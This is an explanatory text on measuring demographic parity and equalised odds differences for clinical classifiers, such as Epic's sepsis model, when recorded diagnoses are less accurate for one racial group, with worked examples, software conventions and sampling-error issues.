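# Demographic parity and equalised odds differences for clinical classifiers when labels are less accurate for one racial group

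## Clinical classifiers, recorded diagnoses and label noise

A clinical classifier is a computer program that uses a patient's data to predict, yes or no, whether the patient has or will develop a condition. Hospitals and researchers often use two measures to audit classifiers for differences between racial groups. The demographic parity difference compares how often the classifier flags patients in each group, and the equalised odds difference compares its error rates across groups. To count errors, an auditor needs to know which patients were ill, but usually has only the diagnoses in the medical record. Some of those diagnoses are wrong, and they may be wrong more often for one racial group than for another. This section defines the terms needed to interpret the two differences in that case, and illustrates most of them with one widely used program.

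### From patient data to a flag

Sepsis is a dangerous condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and hospitals try to catch it early. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, offers its customers a sepsis classifier. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports Epic's count of 731 hospitals using the second version in August 2025. The classifier's inputs, or features, include the patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs and medication. Each health system trains the classifier on its own past patients, using a fitting procedure that searches their records for combinations of features that went along with sepsis. Every 15 minutes, the trained classifier turns a patient's current features into a risk score between 0 and 100 and flags the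 patient if the score reaches a chosen threshold. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, high scores set off alerts to the staff.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the same program in a health system in the north-eastern United States without showing clinicians the scores. Their data cover 198,494 encounters (hospital visits or stays) between March and August 2024. They used each encounter's highest score before the onset of sepsis or before discharge. With a threshold of 9, the program flagged 21.2% of encounters.

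People disagree about how to choose the threshold. The value of 9 comes from the Youden index, which gives equal weight to flagging patients who have the condition and not flagging those who don't. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, object to this criterion because missed cases and false alarms almost never matter equally in medicine. They would derive the threshold from the consequences of treating and not treating. In their example, a model for ovarian tumours, a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every malignant tumour that gets one. Every rate defined below depends on the threshold as well as the model. To catch 60% of the recorded sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues needed a threshold of 14 at one health system and 37 at another.

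### The two-by-two table

Each encounter falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the classifier flagged it and whether a diagnosis was recorded. The rates that Dutta and colleagues published for the threshold of 9 can be used to calculate the number of encounters in each cell, to within about a hundred because of rounding.

| | Recorded as sepsis | Not recorded as sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
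| Flag | 4,806 (true positives) | 37,184 (false positives) | 41,990 |
| No flag | 1,026 (false negatives) | 155,478 (true negatives) | 156,504 |
| Total | 5,832 | 192,662 | 198,494 |

Four quantities follow from such a table, and an auditor computes each of them separately for every racial group:

- **Prevalence** is the share of a group that truly has the condition. The closest figure in the table is the share with a record of sepsis, 5,832 of 198,494, or 2.9%.
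- **Selection rate** is the share of a group that the classifier flags: 41,990 of 198,494, or 21.2%.
- **True positive rate (TPR)** is the share of cases that the classifier flags: 4,806 of 5,832, or 82.4%. Medical papers call it sensitivity, and machine-learning papers often call it recall.
- **False positive rate (FPR)** is the share of non-cases that the classifier flags: 37,184 of 192,662, or 19.3%. It equals one minus the specificity.

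The denominators differ greatly. Non-cases outnumber cases by 33 to 1, so with an FPR of 19.3%, false positives make up almost nine tenths of all flags. The selection rate is the only one of the four that an auditor can compute without the diagnosis columns.

Calibration concerns the score before anyone applies a threshold. Among patients to whom a calibrated model assigns a 10% risk, 10% have the condition. The sepsis score does not work this way. As Dutta and colleagues point out, a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

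### True labels and recorded labels

The columns of the table depend on labels, which mark each patient as a case or a non-case. The true label, Y, is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not. The recorded label, Ỹ, is the value in the dataset. Ŷ is the classifier's output. The true TPR is P(Ŷ=1 given Y=1), while the 82.4% above is a recorded TPR, P(Ŷ=1 given Ỹ=1). The same distinction applies to the FPR. Nobody observes Y for every patient in a large dataset, so nearly all published rates are recorded rates.

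A patient with pneumonia can be labelled a case in one dataset and a non-case in another, because datasets derive their labels from different records. In a dataset built from billing data, the patient gets a 1 if a coder entered the diagnosis code for pneumonia. In one built from laboratory results, the patient gets a 1 if a test came back positive, and may well get a 0 if nobody ordered the test. For X-ray collections, a language model may convert a phrase such as "probable pneumonia" in the radiologist's free-text report into a 1.

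Wong and colleagues labelled sepsis using Sepsis-3, a consensus definition common in research. They counted a patient as a case if the patient's organ function worsened by at least two points on a standard scale and clinicians suspected an infection at around the same time. As evidence of suspicion, they required an order for a culture of blood or another body fluid and at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient with sepsis who had no culture ordered and received no antibiotics therefore has Ỹ=0, which Wong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

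Other rules give other labels. Dutta and colleagues applied three definitions to the same 198,494 encounters:

| Definition | Main use | Recorded cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 2.9% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 2.0% |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 1.2% |

This spread comes partly from disagreement about what should count as sepsis and partly from errors about particular patients. Both have a similar effect on a classifier's measured performance. For one model and one set of encounters, the chance that the model scored a random case above a random non-case was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.85 under the surveillance definition and 0.94 under the reporting definition.

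### Two ways for a label to be wrong

Label noise means that some recorded labels (Ỹ) differ from the true ones (Y). The missed-case rate is the share of a group's true cases that the dataset records as healthy, P(Ỹ=0 | Y=1). The false-record rate is the share of a group's healthy patients that it records as cases, P(Ỹ=1 | Y=0). Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, define both rates separately for each group and call the noise group-dependent when the rates differ between groups. Their medical example is a disease that doctors diagnose less reliably in women. Some papers call group-dependent noise "label bias".

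In a made-up example, groups A and B each have 10,000 patients and 500 true cases, a prevalence of 5%. The false-record rate is 1% in both, which adds 95 healthy patients to each group's recorded cases. The missed-case rate is 10% in group A and 40% in group B. Group A therefore has 450 + 95 = 545 recorded cases and group B has 300 + 95 = 395. An analyst who sees only the records would find 5.5% of group A ill and 4.0% of group B, and could not tell this from a real difference in health. Although the false-record rate is the same in both groups, 17% of the recorded cases are false in group A and 24% in group B.

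The example leaves open which 200 cases go missing in group B, and for many purposes that matters as much as the number. Under class-conditional noise, the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true label and the group, so every true case in group B, mild or severe, has the same 40% chance of being labelled 0. Wang and colleagues make this assumption, which keeps the mathematics simple. Under feature-dependent noise, the chance also depends on the patient's features, as when doctors overlook mild cases more often than severe ones.

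Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, added feature-dependent label noise to mammogram data. Radiologists grade breast tissue on mammograms from A (mostly fatty) to D (mostly dense), and the researchers trained a classifier to separate A and B (not dense) from C and D (dense). They then changed the label from dense to not dense for 30% of the patients with grade C in one group. They left grade D unchanged because they judged that real mistakes would cluster at the border between B and C. In the largest of their groups, roughly 27% of the dense images would be mislabelled. A class-conditional noise model would match that average but spread the errors evenly over C and D, although all of them fall on C.

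Feature-dependent noise seems the more realistic assumption for most diagnoses, and it is harder to deal with. Borderline patients are hard for both doctors and classifiers, so label errors and prediction errors tend to fall on the same people. Papers also differ in how they use the terms for label noise. *Fair-OBNC* (2024), a paper on repairing labels, uses "group-dependent" and "instance-dependent" as two names for noise that depends on the sensitive attribute, such as race, whereas Wang and colleagues treat group-dependent noise as a simplification of instance-dependent noise.

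### The same errors in training and in testing

Developers train a classifier to predict recorded labels and then evaluate its predictions against recorded labels too. Most commonly, they split one dataset at random. Stanley and colleagues, for example, used 60% of their images for training, 20% for validation, where they chose the threshold, and 20% for testing.

A random split keeps the test patients out of the training data, but it leaves systematic label errors in both parts at about the same rate. If the dataset records 40% of group B's cases as healthy, then about 40% of them are recorded as healthy in each part. Suppose the model learns this pattern and gives low scores to the kind of group B patient whom doctors tend to overlook. Those patients are also labelled healthy in the test set, so the evaluation counts each missed case as a true negative. Stanley and colleagues had introduced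 the label errors themselves, so they could avoid this problem by testing against the original labels, which a hospital does not have.

Testing on patients from another place or period, which Van Calster and colleagues call external validation, may not reveal label errors if the same rule assigns the labels in both datasets. Dutta and colleagues trained their model on encounters from early 2023 and tested it on encounters from 2024. Both sets of Sepsis-3 labels came from a rule that requires a culture and antibiotics, so patients whom clinicians did not treat were counted as non-cases in both years, even if they had sepsis.

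### Race as a recorded variable

An audit by race needs each patient's race, which, like the diagnosis, comes from a record. US federal standards shape the available categories. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) reports that the 1977 standard had four racial categories and treated Hispanic origin separately, as an ethnicity. The 1997 revision split Asian from Pacific Islander and made self-identification the preferred method. The 2024 revision merged race and ethnicity into one question and added a category for Middle Eastern or North African people.

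Hospitals follow such standards unevenly. At the teaching hospital in *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data*, registration clerks ask for the information and type in the answer, but only if they remember to ask and feel comfortable doing so. Elsewhere, clerks have judged race by looking at the patient, according to *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems*. The same paper cites a comparison of race and ethnicity in health records with patients' own reports, in which the records were correct for 70.9% of Black patients and 83.8% of Hispanic patients. *Gaps in the Identification of Child Race and Ethnicity* found that a children's emergency department had recorded the wrong race or ethnicity for 56 of 206 children, including all 15 non-Hispanic children whose parents described them as multiracial.

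Both sepsis studies grouped patients coarsely by self-reported race from the health record. Wong and colleagues put American Indian, Middle Eastern, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients, among others, into a single category called "other". At one of their health systems, that category had 756 encounters and 7 recorded cases of sepsis, far too few for a usable TPR. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) cites evidence that small changes in how researchers define the groups can double a measured disparity.

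Auditors still use race because they cannot detect a racial gap without it. Mahamadou and colleagues reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI, and 64% of them grouped patients by race or ethnicity. Auditors also need to check for a gap when race is left out of a model's inputs, because a classifier can treat groups differently without being given race. Stanley and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model identified patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays almost without error.

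Under Sepsis-3, Dutta and colleagues recorded sepsis in 3.3% of White patients' encounters and 2.1% of Black patients' encounters. Black patients at these hospitals may have had less sepsis, for instance if they were younger on average, or clinicians may have ordered cultures and antibiotics for a smaller share of the Black patients who had it. Recorded rates were also higher for White patients under the other two definitions, but those definitions draw on the same records of care, so they cannot show which explanation is right. With the model and its threshold fixed, an auditor can compare how often it flags each group without knowing the explanation. A comparison of TPRs and FPRs does depend on it, because a patient whose sepsis was missed in the records is counted as not having sepsis.

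## Computing the two differences across racial groups

Demographic parity and equalised odds are criteria that a classifier either meets or fails. The corresponding differences measure how far a classifier is from meeting each criterion.

### The criteria and the measures

Write G for a patient's racial group. A classifier satisfies demographic parity if any two groups a and b have the same selection rate:

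P(Ŷ=1 | G=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | G=b)

This criterion is older than equalised odds and also goes by the names "statistical parity" and "independence". Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, argued against it and proposed equalised odds instead. Their criterion requires the prediction to be independent of the group once the true label is known. For a yes-or-no condition, that comes to two equations:

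P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, G=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, G=b)

P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, G=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, G=b)

The first equation requires equal TPRs and the second equal FPRs. Hardt and colleagues also defined a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which requires only equal TPRs. These definitions use the true label Y, and gaps between rates computed from recorded labels can be larger or smaller than the true gaps.

The demographic parity difference is the largest group selection rate minus the smallest. The equalised odds difference is the larger of two gaps, the largest TPR minus the smallest and the largest FPR minus the smallest. A value of 0 for either difference means the groups in the sample meet that criterion exactly.

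### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has made predictions for three groups, and assume for now that every label is correct.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Cases | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| True positives | 160 | 150 | 41 |
| False positives | 80 | 64 | 36 |
| Prevalence | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Selection rate | 240/1,000 = 0.240 | 214/1,000 = 0.214 | 77/500 = 0.154 |
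| TPR | 160/200 = 0.80 | 150/200 = 0.75 | 41/50 = 0.82 |
| FPR | 80/800 = 0.10 | 64/800 = 0.08 | 36/450 = 0.08 |

The demographic parity difference is 0.240 − 0.154 = 0.086. The TPR gap is 0.82 − 0.75 = 0.07 and the FPR gap is 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02, so the equalised odds difference is 0.07.

Group C has the lowest selection rate, but the classifier catches a larger share of the cases in C than in either of the other groups. It catches the smallest share in group B, where it misses a quarter of the cases. Readers cannot tell this from the two differences alone (0.086 and 0.07), so an audit should also publish the rates for each group.

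Group C has few flags mainly because it has few cases. The selection rate depends on prevalence as well as on the two error rates:

selection rate = prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR

Group C's selection rate is 0.10 × 0.82 + 0.90 × 0.08 = 0.154. If C had the same error rates but a prevalence of 0.20, like the other groups, its selection rate would be 0.20 × 0.82 + 0.80 × 0.08 = 0.228. The largest gap would then be between A and B, and the demographic parity difference would fall from 0.086 to 0.026.

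A perfect classifier would have a worse demographic parity difference than the imperfect one in the table. It would flag exactly the patients who are ill, so its selection rates would be 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10, a difference of 0.10. Hardt and colleagues raise this as one of their two objections to demographic parity. A perfect classifier does, however, always satisfy equalised odds.

### Conventions that change the number

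Auditors usually compute these measures with a software package, and packages differ in what they compute. Two common open-source ones are Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, and AIF360, which began at IBM. Applied to the worked example, their options for equalised odds give seven different results:

| Convention | Result |
|---|---|
| Fairlearn, default: larger of the TPR and FPR gaps | 0.070 |
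| Fairlearn, averaging option: mean of the two gaps | 0.045 |
| Fairlearn, each group against all patients together | 0.040 |
| AIF360, larger of the two gaps, B against A | 0.050 |
| AIF360, larger of the two gaps, C against A | 0.020 |
| AIF360, average odds difference, B against A | −0.035 |
| AIF360, average odds difference, C against A | 0.000 |

Fairlearn uses the definition above by default. AIF360 compares a group it calls unprivileged with one it calls privileged, and its average odds difference is the mean of the signed differences in FPR and TPR. Group C's TPR is 0.02 higher than group A's and its FPR is 0.02 lower, so the differences cancel and the result is 0. AIF360's documentation states that 0 "indicates equality of odds", which is wrong here because both rates differ.

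The TPR and FPR differences offset each other in the signed average whenever a classifier has a higher TPR and a lower FPR for one group, a pattern an audit should catch. The mean of a group's TPR and FPR is the selection rate the group would have if half its patients were ill. The signed average therefore compares how readily the classifier flags patients in each group, and cannot show whether one group gets better predictions than the other.

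When Fairlearn's developers added their averaging option, one of them pointed out this cancelling, and they decided to take absolute values before averaging (Fairlearn, *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*). Another participant objected to any average, because a very good FPR can offset a very bad miss rate, and advised people to report the two separately. A user complained about the signed average in AIF360's *Issues* in April 2024. AIF360 also offers an average of the absolute gaps and a measure that takes the larger of the two, but clinical audits do use the signed average. Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024), in *Preparing for the bedside*, applied it to a postpartum depression model and counted values between −0.1 and 0.1 as fair.

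**Reference group or largest pair.** With A as the reference group, the TPR differences are −0.05 for B and +0.02 for C. These comparisons leave out the largest gap, which is 0.07 between B and C, but they show which group is worse off and always use the same comparison group, usually the largest one. Merging B and C into a single "non-reference" group hides more. The merged group's TPR is 191/250 = 0.764, only 0.036 below A, because C's higher TPR partly offsets B's lower one. Liu and colleagues compared White and non-White patients in this way.

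**Ratios.** Some audits divide the selection rates instead of subtracting them. AIF360 calls this ratio disparate impact. For group C against group A, it is 0.154/0.240 = 0.64. Liu and colleagues took 0.8 to 1.25 as the fair range for the ratio and −0.1 to 0.1 for the difference. Group C's difference, 0.086 in size, is within the fair range, but its ratio is not. Using a ratio instead of a difference can also change which error rate determines the equalised odds result. Fairlearn defines the equalised odds ratio as the smaller of the TPR ratio and the FPR ratio. In the example these are 0.91 and 0.80, so the equalised odds ratio reflects false positives, while the equalised odds difference reflects missed cases.

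Another weakness of ratios is that their size depends on which outcome the auditor counts, whereas a difference only changes sign. The lowest TPR is 91% of the highest, but the lowest miss rate (0.18 in group C) is only 72% of the highest (0.25 in group B). AIF360 requires the user to name one of the two predictions as favourable and defines the selection rate as the share of patients who receive it. If a user names "no flag" as favourable, the ratio for group C against group A becomes 0.846/0.760 = 1.11, and the same classifier passes.

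The limit of 0.8 comes from the four-fifths rule in US federal employment law, where a lower ratio counts as initial evidence of discrimination that a court would then examine. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* states that the rule has no validity outside that setting, and nothing in medicine supports it either. A ratio of 0.64 might reflect neglect, or it might mostly reflect a difference in prevalence, as in group C.

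### Dependence on the threshold

Both differences describe a classifier at one threshold. They are 0 when the threshold is so low that the classifier flags everyone or so high that it flags no one, and they can rise and fall in between.

Suppose healthy patients' scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both groups. Cases' scores have the same spread, but their mean is 2.0 in one group and 1.8 in the other. With a threshold of 0, the classifier catches 98% of cases in the first group and 96% in the second. With a threshold of 2 it catches 50% and 42%, and with a threshold of 4 it catches 2.3% and 1.4%. The equalised odds difference rises from 0.013 to 0.079 and then falls to 0.009, although the model has not changed. Hardt and colleagues note that a score satisfies equalised odds at every threshold only if it is independent of group among cases and also among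 non-cases. An auditor should therefore use the threshold that the hospital will use, and ideally report the gaps for a range around it.

A classifier's flags can change even when its threshold stays fixed. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) used a language model with 24 billion parameters to classify people in US census data as employed or not, and audited it by sex. They then ran the same model on the same records, with the same threshold, in a compressed, less precise number format that companies use to save computing costs. The share of people selected rose from 45% to 54%. The demographic parity difference fell from 0.0567 to 0.0417, and the equalised odds difference fell from 0.0515 to 0.0394. With a tolerance of 0.05, the model went from failing the audit to passing it.

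When Zhang and Chu made the compressed version select as many people as the original, it failed demographic parity again, so its earlier pass had depended on selecting more people. They don't conclude that the compressed version is fairer. For every gap whose verdict changed, the sampling interval included the tolerance, so the data were compatible with either verdict. Smaller changes in arithmetic that left the stored model untouched altered some individual decisions but none of the verdicts in their planned, unweighted tests. The practical lesson for a hospital is to audit the version it will run and to be wary of any verdict when the gap is close to the tolerance.

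### Sampling error

The three groups are samples, and other patients from the same populations would have given different rates. A common approximation for the 95% margin of error of a rate p, measured on n patients, is 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n). Group C's TPR is calculated from its 50 cases, not all 500 patients, so its margin is 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18/50), or about 0.11. The true TPR could plausibly lie between 0.71 and 0.93. For group B, with 200 cases, the margin is 0.06.

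The TPR gap of 0.07 between groups B and C has a margin of 0.12, so it is compatible with no difference. A gap of this size would just reach the usual standard of significance if each group contained 260 cases. At a prevalence of 10%, group C would need about 2,600 patients to supply that many. The demographic parity difference is more precise because selection rates use every patient. Its margin is 0.04, so the observed difference of 0.086 is clearly above 0.

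Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, also argue that the number of cases in the smaller group limits an audit of equalised odds. They tested an audit procedure on synthetic patients grouped in 15 ways, such as by race, income or housing. The size of a gap had a rank correlation of only 0.56 with how often the procedure found it significant. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap that the sample could have detected. An audit that reports "no significant difference" should therefore also report the smallest difference it could have detected.

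When a group is small, a fixed limit on the difference can give inconsistent results. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) applied a limit of ±0.1 for the difference in selection rates to data on criminal defendants. For one small group, the result depended on how the data were split for training and testing, and about half the splits gave a violation.

Subtracting the smallest rate from the largest also tends to overstate the difference between groups, because chance pushes some groups' rates up and others' down, and the calculation picks out the extremes. Suppose that all three groups in the example had the same true TPR of 0.78, the rate for all 450 cases together. With 200, 200 and 50 cases, the gap between the largest and smallest observed TPR would still average about 0.07, the same as the gap in the example. If the groups had the same true selection rate, the gap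 in observed selection rates would average 0.025, well below the 0.086 in the example.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this upward bias affects all six common summary measures they examined and grows as the groups get smaller. Splitting the same patients into more racial categories therefore makes a classifier look less fair. The bootstrap, a standard way to compute an interval by repeatedly resampling the data at random and recalculating the measure, doesn't solve the problem because the interval forms around a value that is already too high. In their simulation of 100 groups with identical true performance, the 95% bootstrap interval for the variance between groups missed the true value of 0 in all 1,000 attempts.

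Lum and colleagues showed that subtracting the average sampling variance exactly corrects the variance of the rates across groups. In the worked example, the variance of the three TPRs is 0.0013 and the average sampling variance is 0.0016, so the corrected estimate is below 0 and there is no evidence that the TPRs differ. Lum and colleagues also derived a correction for use with the bootstrap. When they applied it to a model that predicts income from census data, a TPR disparity between racial groups that had looked statistically certain was no longer distinguishable from 0.

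Neither correction works directly on the equalised odds difference. An auditor can instead shuffle the group labels separately within cases and non-cases, recompute the difference, and repeat this many times to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the observed one. Roy and colleagues test their gaps this way. An audit of many groups or several measures also needs a correction for multiple comparisons, or some group will fail by chance.

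### Variation between runs

A language model used as a classifier may give different answers about the same patient when asked more than once. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured this with FairMedAgent, a tool for testing language models that make a series of clinical decisions. They gave a model each of 16 invented patient descriptions ten times, unchanged, and recorded six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to move the patient to intensive care. Pairs of runs disagreed on 8.7% of the decisions. The rate ranged from 2.2% for intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no stated criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

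Suppose that a classifier classifies 8.7% of group C's cases differently between any two runs. Its TPR on the same 50 cases would then vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The margin of 0.11 already allows for this variation, but two auditors with the same model and the same patients would get different gaps, and either could pick the more convenient run.

Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0 removed the disagreement between repeated answers for three of four models that the researchers ran on their own computer. For a model accessed over the internet, answers still differed in 2.3% of comparisons. Taking the majority of five answers removed 39% of the disagreement in the main model. However, an audit that does this tests a different classifier from one that gives a single answer, so it helps only if the hospital will also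 take the majority of five answers.

Some audits of language models change only the race in a patient's description and count how often the decision flips. If race has no effect, the expected flip rate equals the rate of disagreement between identical runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues showed that a real effect raises the flip rate above this level by only the square of the effect's size. For example, if changing the race raises the chance of a decision by 10 percentage points, the flip rate rises by 1 point. A flip rate no higher than the disagreement between identical runs is therefore not evidence of fairness. Counting the flips in each direction is a better test, though effects that run in opposite directions for different patients can still cancel out.

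### Why the criteria conflict

A classifier cannot in general satisfy demographic parity and equalised odds together. The formula for the selection rate can be rearranged:

selection rate = FPR + prevalence × (TPR − FPR)

If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different prevalence, their selection rates differ by the prevalence gap times (TPR − FPR). This difference is 0 only if TPR equals FPR, which means the classifier flags ill and healthy patients at the same rate and its output doesn't help distinguish them. With a TPR of 0.80, an FPR of 0.10 and prevalences of 0.20 and 0.10, the demographic parity difference is 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07. The difference is larger for more informative classifiers because their TPR exceeds their FPR by more.

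Equalised odds also conflicts with calibration. Hardt and colleagues cite a result by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, which has a short proof. If a score is calibrated within a group, the group's average score equals its prevalence, π. Equalised odds, applied to scores, requires cases to have the same average score s₁ in both groups, and non-cases to have the same average score s₀. The average score in each group is then s₀ + π(s₁ − s₀), which must equal π if the score is calibrated. If π differs between the groups, this can hold in both only if s₀ = 0 and s₁ = 1. Every case then has a score of 1 and every non-case a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

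This conflict matters when clinicians interpret a flag, because a flagged patient's probability of being ill depends on the prevalence in their group, even when error rates are equal. With a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 in both groups, 67% of flagged patients are ill in the group with a prevalence of 0.20, but only 47% in the group with a prevalence of 0.10.

### An audit of cardiac amyloidosis models

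In transthyretin cardiac amyloidosis, protein deposits stiffen the heart. Treatment can halt the disease, but doctors often diagnose it years late, and they miss it more often in Black patients. *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models* (Hourmozdi, Easton and colleagues, 2025) compares models that detect it. The data came from an 11-hospital health system and included 176 confirmed cases and 3,192 other patients with heart failure. Prevalence was 20% among the 302 Black patients and 4% among the 2,666 White patients.

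The study dropped one model because it did no better than chance. Of the other three, the Mayo score uses age, sex, blood pressure history and heart measurements, while EchoNet-LVH and EchoGo analyse ultrasound videos. The study published each group's TPR and specificity, along with the ratio of selection rates. The two differences in this table are calculated from those figures, with some rounding error.

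| | Mayo score | EchoNet-LVH | EchoGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR, White / Black | 0.64 / 0.68 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.83 / 0.88 |
| FPR, White / Black | 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.18 |
| Equalised odds difference | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Selection rate, Black to White | 1.55 | 3.85 | 2.91 |
| Demographic parity difference | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

The Mayo score comes close to equalised odds but does not achieve demographic parity or equal positive predictive value. It flagged Black patients 1.55 times as often as White patients, and a flag was 3.44 times as likely to be correct for a Black patient. Both ratios are almost entirely due to the difference in prevalence between the two groups.

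EchoNet-LVH had a TPR 0.02 lower and an FPR 0.03 higher for Black patients, so it did slightly worse for them on both measures. Because the gaps have opposite signs, AIF360's signed average would be 0.005, which looks like near-perfect fairness. EchoGo's FPR gap of 0.10 is the largest error gap in the table. Healthy Black patients would go through unnecessary follow-up tests about twice as often as healthy White patients.

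Hourmozdi and colleagues prioritised equal opportunity, which they measured as the ratio of miss rates, because missed diagnoses are the existing harm to Black patients. All three models met this criterion for Black patients, and they concluded that the risk of harm from bias was low, but the data support a weaker conclusion. With only 59 Black cases, the margin of error for EchoNet-LVH's TPR gap of 0.02 is about 0.16, so the data cannot rule out that the model detects a much smaller share of cases among Black patients. The criterion also does not account for EchoGo's false positives.

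The study also had two smaller groups, Hispanic patients and "other or unknown", with fewer than ten cases each. Including them raises EchoNet-LVH's equalised odds difference from 0.03 to 0.24, because its TPR in the "other or unknown" group was 0.78. One or two patients could account for much of that increase.

Hourmozdi and colleagues chose the number of comparison patients so that about 5% of the sample would have the disease. The selection rates and the demographic parity difference would be different in a hospital where the disease is more or less common. They also left out 1,432 of 4,800 patients because at least one of the ultrasound models gave no usable prediction for them. If predictions are missing more often in one racial group, a hospital's real gaps will differ from the published ones.

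### Which criterion suits a medical decision

Demographic parity makes most sense when a flag gives access to something useful and the groups need it equally. For example, a hospital might have places in a support programme and no reason to think that need differs by race. Demographic parity is also practical because it requires no diagnoses. Fairlearn suggests considering it when the data contain known biases, or are accurate but reflect an injustice.

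The argument from injustice works better for hiring than for medicine. If unfair conditions have made one group sicker, more of its members need to be flagged, and equal selection rates would deny them care. EchoNet-LVH flagged about 3.6% of White patients. At the same rate, it would flag only 11 of the 302 Black patients, although there were 59 cases among them.

Hardt and colleagues also object that equal selection rates do not depend on which patients in each group are selected. In the worked example, a hospital could raise group C's selection rate to group A's 0.240 by flagging 43 more patients at random, which would reduce the demographic parity difference from 0.086 to 0.026. Only 9 of the 423 unflagged patients in C are ill, so the hospital would find about one more case and send 42 healthy people for further tests.

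Equalised odds avoids these problems because it compares patients with the same true condition. It allows more flags in one group if more of its members are ill, and it exposes a classifier that works well only for the majority. But the usual measure takes the larger of the gaps in missed cases and false alarms, so it gives the two equal weight. Roy and colleagues argue that the choice of which gap to compare should depend on what happens after a flag. For a readmission model, they would compare miss rates, because a false alarm leads to unneeded home visits but a missed patient goes home without support. For sepsis they would also compare miss rates, at a fixed rate of alarms, because delays in treatment lead to deaths. In models that predict death in hospital, false positives can also do serious harm, since a high score may lead doctors to discuss limiting treatment with a family too early.

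When missed cases are the main concern, the equal opportunity difference is the more direct measure, and an auditor can report the FPRs next to it. Like the equalised odds difference, it depends on recorded diagnoses, so the TPR leaves out cases that doctors never found.

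## Checking whether labels are less accurate for one group

Dutta and colleagues found sepsis recorded in 3.3% of White patients' encounters and 2.1% of Black patients' encounters. This gap could come from a difference in health or in recording. An auditor cannot tell which by studying the diagnosis column more closely or by collecting more records of the same kind.

### Why the records alone cannot explain a gap

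The share of a group with a recorded diagnosis depends on three quantities:

recorded prevalence = prevalence × (1 − missed-case rate) + (1 − prevalence) × false-record rate

Recorded sepsis rates of 3.3% among White patients and 2.1% among Black patients can occur whether or not hospitals miss a larger share of Black patients' cases. Suppose no patient without sepsis is recorded as having it. If hospitals miss 20% of cases in both groups, the true prevalence is 4.1% among White patients and 2.6% among Black patients. If the true prevalence is instead 4.1% in both groups, hospitals miss 20% of White patients' cases and 49% of Black patients' cases.

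Comparing patients with the same features does not remove the ambiguity. Among 60-year-olds with a fever, for example, the share with a record of sepsis is the share who have sepsis multiplied by the share of those cases that staff record. The dataset contains only the product, so if that product is lower for Black patients, either factor could be the reason.

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) uses causal diagrams to describe the problem, with an arrow meaning that one thing directly affects another. In the basic diagram, features → Y → Ỹ, a patient's features affect whether the patient is ill (Y), and illness affects the recorded label (Ỹ). A real difference in health between racial groups adds a link between race and Y, while a difference in recording adds a link between race and Ỹ that bypasses Y. The paper calls the recorded label a biased proxy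 when this second link is present. Without it, patients with the same true label have the same chance of a wrong record whatever their race, so the recorded label's false positive and false negative rates are equal across groups.

Since nobody observes Y, the two diagrams can fit the same data on features, race and recorded labels equally well. Mhasawade and colleagues consider it an open question how to identify a biased proxy without either the medical knowledge to draw the right diagram or a second proxy known to be unbiased. An auditor therefore has to start with how the labels were produced. Undertesting, faulty measurement and the use of healthcare costs in place of illness are three well-studied reasons why labels are less accurate for one racial group.

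### Undertesting

Many datasets count a patient as healthy if nobody ordered the relevant test. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, use the term "disparate censorship" for any difference between groups in the share of patients tested, because a missing test hides the true label. They define undertesting more narrowly, as a lower chance of getting the test at the same risk of disease. If P₀(T=1 | r) and P₁(T=1 | r) are the chances that patients with risk r in groups 0 and 1 get the test, group 1 is undertested relative to group 0 when

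∫ max(0, P₀(T=1 | r) − P₁(T=1 | r)) dr > 0

The integral adds up the gaps at every level of risk where group 1 gets fewer tests and ignores the levels where it gets more. Under this definition, two groups can each be undertested relative to the other, at different levels of risk.

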